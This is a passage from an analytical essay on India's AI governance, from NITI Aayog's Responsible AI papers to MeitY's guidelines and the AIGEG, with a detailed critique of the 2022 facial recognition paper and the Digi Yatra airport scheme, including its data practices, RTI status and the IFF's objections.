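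The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the role of the proposed body was unclear and that the rules for companies were weak. The text of the November draft largely supports these objections. It gives the body seven functions, from updating the principles to representing India abroad, but no authority over the regulators it is supposed to coordinate. Companies would regulate themselves unless a system was high-risk, and NITI Aayog was still asking the public how to identify those systems. However, the draft provided for compulsory audits in the riskiest cases, so it was stricter on companies than the paper that replaced it.

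NITI Aayog gave several reasons for regulating AI lightly. Part 1 argued that regulation had historically lagged behind technology and that nobody yet understood AI's risks well enough to design lasting rules. The November draft added that India was behind in private investment in AI, and that public awareness and market forces had led companies in many other countries to regulate themselves. Satish and Syal thought existing regulators should stay in charge for now, because a second set of rules could conflict with theirs and raise the cost of compliance.

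The argument about existing regulators is strongest in finance. In 2019 SEBI, the securities regulator, had told brokers and mutual funds to report the AI systems they used, so it was already building an inventory. Welfare has no obvious equivalent. Market forces don't help there either, since a pension applicant can't switch to another government. The light approach therefore offers the least to the people NITI Aayog described in its own discussion of exclusion.

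### From the proposed council to MeitY's guidelines

There is no known evidence that the government ever created the Council for Ethics and Technology. Part 2 therefore lacked the body that was supposed to help identify the high-risk uses that compulsory rules would cover. Around the start of 2022, the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, was already addressing its advice on the two papers to MeitY, which was taking over as the lead agency for AI.

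MeitY published a draft of its own framework in January 2025 and the final India AI Governance Guidelines that November. The guidelines have seven "sutras", or guiding maxims, adapted from a Reserve Bank of India framework for AI in finance: trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

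Four of the sutras largely overlap with NITI Aayog's principles on equality, inclusion, accountability, transparency and safety. This is weak evidence of influence, since most lists of AI principles cover these subjects. Privacy no longer has its own heading, though India had passed a data protection law by then. The clearest departure is "innovation over restraint". NITI Aayog had spoken of balancing innovation against risk, whereas MeitY's maxim usually puts innovation first.

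The guidelines also kept the preference for voluntary measures. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, criticised them for relying largely on industry self-regulation and doubted whether they counted as a regulatory document. Business Today's *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety* gave them more weight, describing them as a signal to companies that regulation was coming.

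In 2026 the government set up a coordinating body, the AIGEG, that does part of the proposed council's job. Its members include the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, NITI Aayog's chief executive and the secretaries of several departments, according to *Centre Sets Up AI Governance Body To Align Policy Across Ministries*, an Inc42 report. The AIGEG aligns AI policy across ministries, looks for gaps in regulation and issues guidelines to help ensure that companies comply with Indian law. A committee of technology and policy experts advises it.

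The AIGEG probably has more influence than the council would have had, because its members run the departments that have to act. But NITI Aayog wanted an independent body that included civil society and social scientists, and the AIGEG's named members are officials. The expert committee is closer to the original idea, though it advises the officials rather than sitting alongside them.

Sectoral regulators have continued to write their own rules, as Part 2 recommended. On 30 October 2026, the telecoms regulator released draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecommunications. In *TRAI & AI*, Rai (2026) presented them as a roadmap for AI governance in India.

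The government's position on a general AI law also changed that autumn. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focusing on safety and deepfakes. He still wanted industry to take primary responsibility for the risks and called for a "techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Only months earlier, the government had said a law across all sectors wasn't needed at that stage. The paper missed its deadline, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation that the most advanced models had developed further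 in the meantime. In 2021, NITI Aayog had given much the same reason for avoiding detailed regulation.

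## The 2022 facial recognition paper and Digi Yatra

NITI Aayog's third Responsible AI paper was the first to apply the seven principles to a real system. The paper covered facial recognition, with Digi Yatra as the case study, and came out a month before the scheme opened at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi airports. Digi Yatra is a fairly mild use of the technology because passengers volunteer for it, but most of the criticism was about police using facial recognition on people who haven't volunteered.

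### One face against one record, or against many

A facial recognition system finds a face in an image, turns its features into numbers and compares them with stored images. In verification, the system compares one face with one record to check whether the person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks. In identification, it compares one face with many records to find out who someone is. Police mostly use identification, often on people who don't know a camera has captured them, and the images are usually worse than those used in verification.

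Errors increase with the number of comparisons. At an illustrative false match rate of 0.1 per cent, the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 1,000 comparisons.

| Illustrative use | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor at a gate, against one record | 1 | 0.001 |
| One police photo, against 10,000 records | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 passers-by, each against 10,000 records | 10 million | 10,000 |

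If the person in the police photo is among the 10,000, the search produces about ten wrong names along with the right one. If not, every name is wrong. Police could set the software to require a closer likeness before it reports a match. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, only about one search in ten would produce a wrong name, but the software would miss more of the people it should find.

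NITI Aayog also cited an audit that tested four commercial systems on Indian electoral rolls and found average error rates of 0.5 per cent for men and 3 per cent for women.

### A passenger's data, from enrolment to deletion

Passengers enrol once in the Digi Yatra app. They verify their identity through Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and take a selfie, according to *Facial recognition technology DigiYatra launched at three Indian airports* (Baker, 2022). The app stores the resulting credential in an encrypted wallet on the phone.

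Before a flight, the passenger scans the code on the boarding pass and shares the travel details and credential with the departure airport. The airline sends the airport its flight schedule and passenger list, according to the *DigiYatra Overview* from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Cameras at the checkpoints then compare the passenger's face with the record.

NITI Aayog classed airport boarding as verification. That is right if each gate uses the boarding pass to find the passenger's record. But a gate that relied on the face alone would have to compare it with the records of everyone who had sent their data to the airport that day, which could be thousands of people at a busy airport.

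Under the policy, the airport deletes the face data 24 hours after departure by default, but there are two security exceptions. The operators can "change the data purge settings based on security requirements on a need basis", and they can share passenger data with any security or government agency under whatever protocols apply at the time.

NITI Aayog noted both exceptions. It wanted an ethics committee to define the first and suggested that the same committee write the rules for sharing data between agencies. Those rules would have to pass the Supreme Court's test in the Puttaswamy privacy case, which requires an intrusion to have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. NITI Aayog also pointed out that the policy set no clear deletion rules for passengers' other data, or for face data in other registries.

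### NITI Aayog's evaluation of a scheme it had helped to build

In 2021 the Digi Yatra Foundation, the non-profit company that runs the scheme, asked NITI Aayog to find a start-up to develop the system. NITI Aayog set up a committee of specialists and ran a challenge with the foundation, Amazon Web Services and the Atal Innovation Mission, a government programme that supports start-ups. The organisers gave entrants a dataset of 11,157 images of 1,000 people in varying degrees of disguise, and planned to pilot the chosen design at three airports. NITI Aayog did not name the winner in its paper.

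NITI Aayog was evaluating a scheme whose developer it had helped to choose, and it counted its own challenge among the scheme's safeguards against wrongful exclusion. The challenge was a weak safeguard because it used photos of people in disguise, which can test whether software copes with beards and sunglasses but not whether it fails more often for women. NITI Aayog gave no error rates for the system, although it told other public bodies to publish theirs.

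NITI Aayog still criticised parts of Digi Yatra. It objected to letting the "head of the family" consent on behalf of a spouse or dependent parents. It found that the planned complaints system covered only airlines and online travel agencies, and asked for a proper procedure with appeals. It also said that passengers should have to opt in before cab firms and other businesses could receive their data, and that manual checks should remain available permanently.

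NITI Aayog gave the Digi Yatra policy too much credit for transparency. It praised the published policy as a "strong positive" that other schemes should copy, but it had used version 7.5, which the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) couldn't find through any official source. The IFF had to use version 5.2, from 2018.

NITI Aayog also made recommendations for future public systems:

- **Law:** India should pass a data protection law that binds the police as well as companies and protects biometric data. Separate rules should cover bias and accountability. Public bodies should disclose their systems and set up ethics committees, which would publish annual reports.
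- **Design:** Systems should explain their matches, give no answer when confidence is too low and pass doubtful cases to a person. Developers should report accuracy by gender, age and type of Indian face, and submit to outside audits.
- **Procurement:** Buyers should describe their problem instead of asking for a particular product, and assess the risks before inviting bids. They should publish error rates for different groups, and independent agencies should monitor performance.
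- **Consumers:** People should be able to complain to an ombudsman, and public bodies should use their feedback in regular reviews.

The advice on procurement is probably the most useful, because a department could follow it without waiting for Parliament. A department that has to describe its problem first may also find that it doesn't need facial recognition.

### The IFF's objections, as MediaNama reported them

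The IFF wrote its response with Anupam Guha of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The IFF's earlier *Brief explainer on Niti Aayog's discussion paper on facial recognition technology* called the paper's publication "commendable", but MediaNama's report does not mention this. Other respondents were more favourable. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, broadly supported the recommendations but asked for more safeguards, according to DSCI (2025).

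MediaNama put police use of facial recognition first. The IFF had counted at least 29 projects by state and city police, besides a national system from the National Crime Records Bureau. It complained that NITI Aayog had not dealt with surveillance satisfactorily, although the paper described the problem at some length. The paper listed police systems in several states, cited their use against protesters and warned that mistakes could cause "gross violations of a person's right to life and liberty".

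But the paper proposed hardly any remedies specific to the police, and the IFF was right that it fell short here. It noted that foreign laws typically require written authorisation or a judge's scrutiny before use, and listed American cities that had banned the technology, but recommended neither approach for India. Its introduction said that facial recognition should always be voluntary, which would rule out most police identification, yet its recommendations exempted urgent surveillance from disclosure.

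The objection about government exemptions is less fair to NITI Aayog. MediaNama reported that the draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill of 2022 would let the government exempt agencies of its choice on grounds such as state security. MeitY published that draft after NITI Aayog's paper, so NITI Aayog could not have discussed it. NITI Aayog had also asked for a law that protected privacy against state agencies, "including law enforcement". In the IFF's own summary, *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*, Jain acknowledged that NITI Aayog opposed such exemptions. MediaNama left this out, which makes the IFF and NITI Aayog seem further apart on exemptions than they were. The IFF's related complaint that NITI Aayog called for "rigorous standards" for biometric data without explaining what they would be is fairer.

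Function creep is the spread of a system or its data to uses for which it was not introduced. The IFF accepted that NITI Aayog had discussed the reuse of data. NITI Aayog had also proposed safeguards, including fresh consent for each new purpose and a right to have data deleted. But the IFF argued that systems spread as well as data, and that people get used to cameras in public places without any debate about whether they should be there. NITI Aayog had offered little to address this. Its consent safeguard, for example, would let a passenger refuse to share data with a cab company but would not stop the same software from being used in a railway station.

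The IFF also doubted that explainable facial recognition would help anyone. NITI Aayog wanted systems to show which parts of a face contributed to a match, in a form that operators and the people affected could understand. Jain replied that an officer who arrests the wrong person doesn't care whether the software looked at the nose or the ears. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to the person arrested. An auditor might still learn something, for example that the software relies on the background of a photo. But NITI Aayog promised explanations that would also be useful to operators and the people affected, and the IFF said that practically nobody had deployed such systems.

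### Random error, brittleness and emotion

MediaNama reported two technical objections. One was that NITI Aayog had overlooked stochasticity, meaning that machine learning is probabilistic and will always make some errors. NITI Aayog did not say this as directly, but it did plan for errors, with confidence thresholds, standards for acceptable error rates and human review.

The IFF was right that nobody can eliminate the errors, but Jain's emphasis on their "random nature" is misleading. A finished face-matching program normally gives the same score every time it compares the same two images. Most of the variation comes from differences in lighting, angle and expression between images. The risk also varies from person to person, and the IFF itself pointed to higher error rates for women and people of colour. A woman whom the software rejects at the terminal entrance may well be rejected again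 at the boarding gate.

The other objection was brittleness, which the IFF treated as another name for over-fitting, though the two are different. An over-fitted model has learned the quirks of its training photos, so it performs badly on new photos of the same kind. A brittle model may handle those well and fail only when conditions change. For example, a system trained on passport photos would be brittle but not noticeably over-fitted if it were right 99 per cent of the time on new passport photos but only 60 per cent of the time on night-time CCTV. Over-fitting can make a model more brittle, which may be why the IFF treated them as the same. The distinction matters to a buyer because a developer can detect over-fitting by testing on similar photos held back from training, but someone has to test the system in the conditions where it will operate to find brittleness.

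NITI Aayog had covered much of this without using the word. It discussed poor lighting, masks, software from abroad and tiny changes to images that make a system fail, and it recommended using systems only in the conditions developers designed them for. Jain also overstated the danger by writing that systems will always break down on "new" faces, since phones recognise owners whose faces were never in the training data.

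NITI Aayog's paper doesn't mention emotion recognition. The IFF argued that facial expressions don't correspond to emotions in any simple way, especially across cultures, and that the spread of facial recognition supplies the photos that emotion detection needs. NITI Aayog could reply that its subject was identifying people. Still, a paper about the risks of collecting images of faces could have included a paragraph on what else companies do with them.

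MediaNama also reported the IFF's doubts that Digi Yatra would save passengers time, but left out the calculation behind them. Jain applied an assumed 2 per cent failure rate to the 94,330 travellers who used Bengaluru airport on 21 October 2022 and got about 1,886 unverified passengers a day. This could be too high, because it assumes every traveller uses Digi Yatra. If one in five did, the figure would be about 377. It could also be too low, because Jain listed five checkpoints. If 2 per cent of users failed at each, independently, nearly 10 per cent would fail at least once.

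The IFF asked NITI Aayog to recommend blanket bans on police use of facial recognition and on emotion recognition. It argued that policing in India is so flawed that even a good data protection law would not prevent serious harm from police use. For other public uses, it wanted a framework for judging each case. It also asked for explicit provisions against function creep and for revised recommendations on explainability and data protection. A blanket ban on police use would end a Telangana police system for identifying missing children, which is on NITI Aayog's own list of projects. The IFF's summary doesn't discuss this. Requiring a judge's approval for each search might preserve such uses while blocking others, but only if judges were willing to refuse requests.

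### MediaNama's information request

The aviation ministry answered MediaNama's RTI request by pointing to the Digi Yatra Foundation. MediaNama challenged this, saying it was "unclear" why the public couldn't ask about Digi Yatra when the government called it a ministry initiative and had circulated it as national policy since 2018, Biometric Update reported. The ministry's reply did say the foundation might have the information, according to The Wire's *Digi Yatra not under RTI as run by a private non-profit body*.

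The government repeated its position in February 2024, when V.K. Singh, then a junior aviation minister, told Parliament that the foundation was a non-profit company and "hence" fell outside the RTI Act, according to IANS (2024). But non-profit status alone doesn't exempt a company from the Act, which covers bodies that the government owns, controls or substantially finances. The foundation's initial shareholders were the state-owned Airports Authority of India and five airport companies. Whether the Act applies depends on who controls and finances the foundation, which Singh's reported answer did not address.

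NITI Aayog had also reasoned that because the foundation is a company, it is a "body corporate" and must follow India's 2011 rules on sensitive personal data. So in the government's view, the foundation has to protect passengers' data under those rules, but passengers can't ask it questions they could ask a ministry, such as how often it has used the security exceptions.

Singh also said that agencies approved by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity body, audit the scheme for privacy and security. These audits are useful, but they are not the public reporting of error rates that NITI Aayog had recommended for public systems.

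### The 2024 version and the data protection law

In the 2022 paper, NITI Aayog thanked the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy as its "knowledge partner" and credited two of its own staff with contributing to the writing. In the 2024 disclaimer, NITI Aayog, which had paid for the study, shifted all responsibility for it to Vidhi and declined to confirm that the methodology was accurate. Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues* attributes the argument to NITI Aayog in the headline but credits Vidhi in the text.

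The 2024 version also omits the words "including through covert means" from the 2022 warning that cameras can capture faces from a distance. Like the missing annex entry on non-participants, this omission plays down the danger to people who never agreed to take part, though two edits are weak evidence of a deliberate policy. The 2024 list of abbreviations still includes the Personal Data Protection Bill, which the government withdrew in 2022, and leaves out the law that Parliament later passed.

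That law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023. It includes some of what NITI Aayog had asked for, such as a regulator, penalties and a requirement that consent be informed and involve a clear affirmative action. It does not give biometric data the special protection NITI Aayog wanted, because it has no separate category for sensitive data.

The IFF's prediction about exemptions was correct. The Act lets the government exempt any state body it names, on grounds that include state security and public order. Anyone who processes data to prevent or investigate crime is also exempt from most of the Act's duties. The police can therefore use facial recognition largely outside the law that NITI Aayog had hoped would restrain them.

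MeitY issued the rules under the Act in November 2025, with the main duties to take effect 18 months later, in May 2027. On that timetable, Digi Yatra will have run for more than four years before the Act's consent requirements apply to it.

### Digi Yatra in 2026

Consent had already become a problem by then. In The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024), critics cited reports that airport staff had coerced or deceived passengers into signing up. SFLC.in wrote to the aviation ministry about staff enrolling passengers without their knowledge, and about the shortage of gates for passengers who hadn't enrolled. The ministry said the scheme is voluntary. But NITI Aayog had warned that Digi Yatra would have to pass the Puttaswamy test if it became mandatory "in any way", and a long queue at the only manual gate comes close to making it mandatory.

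Function creep is harder to assess. After rumours that the tax authorities would use Digi Yatra data to catch evaders, the ministry denied sharing any with them, according to The Tatva's *Passenger data via Digi Yatra not used for tax checks, confirms govt*. There is no evidence that the denial was false. But the policy that NITI Aayog reviewed allowed sharing with any government agency, and outsiders can't check by filing an RTI request with the foundation.

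The scheme has still grown quickly. By 30 May 2026, passengers had used it more than 100 million times at 38 airports, and the government planned to reach 65 airports the following year, according to Tech Observer's *Digi Yatra crosses 10 crore uses*. Average processing time at the entrance had fallen from 15 seconds to 5. This counts against the IFF's prediction of delays, although the average can be low even if the software repeatedly fails to recognise a small group of passengers.

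No change in the foundation's position under the RTI Act has come to light since Singh's answer. In November 2026 the ministry began trials for international travel at seven airports, open to Indian citizens with electronic passports on some Air India and IndiGo flights, according to IANS's *Digi Yatra trials for international passengers begin at 7 airports* (2026). Passengers in the trials still have to carry their travel documents. Lalitha reported in *Centre starts DigiYatra trial runs for international flyers in seven cities* (2026) that a wider rollout is due in 2027.
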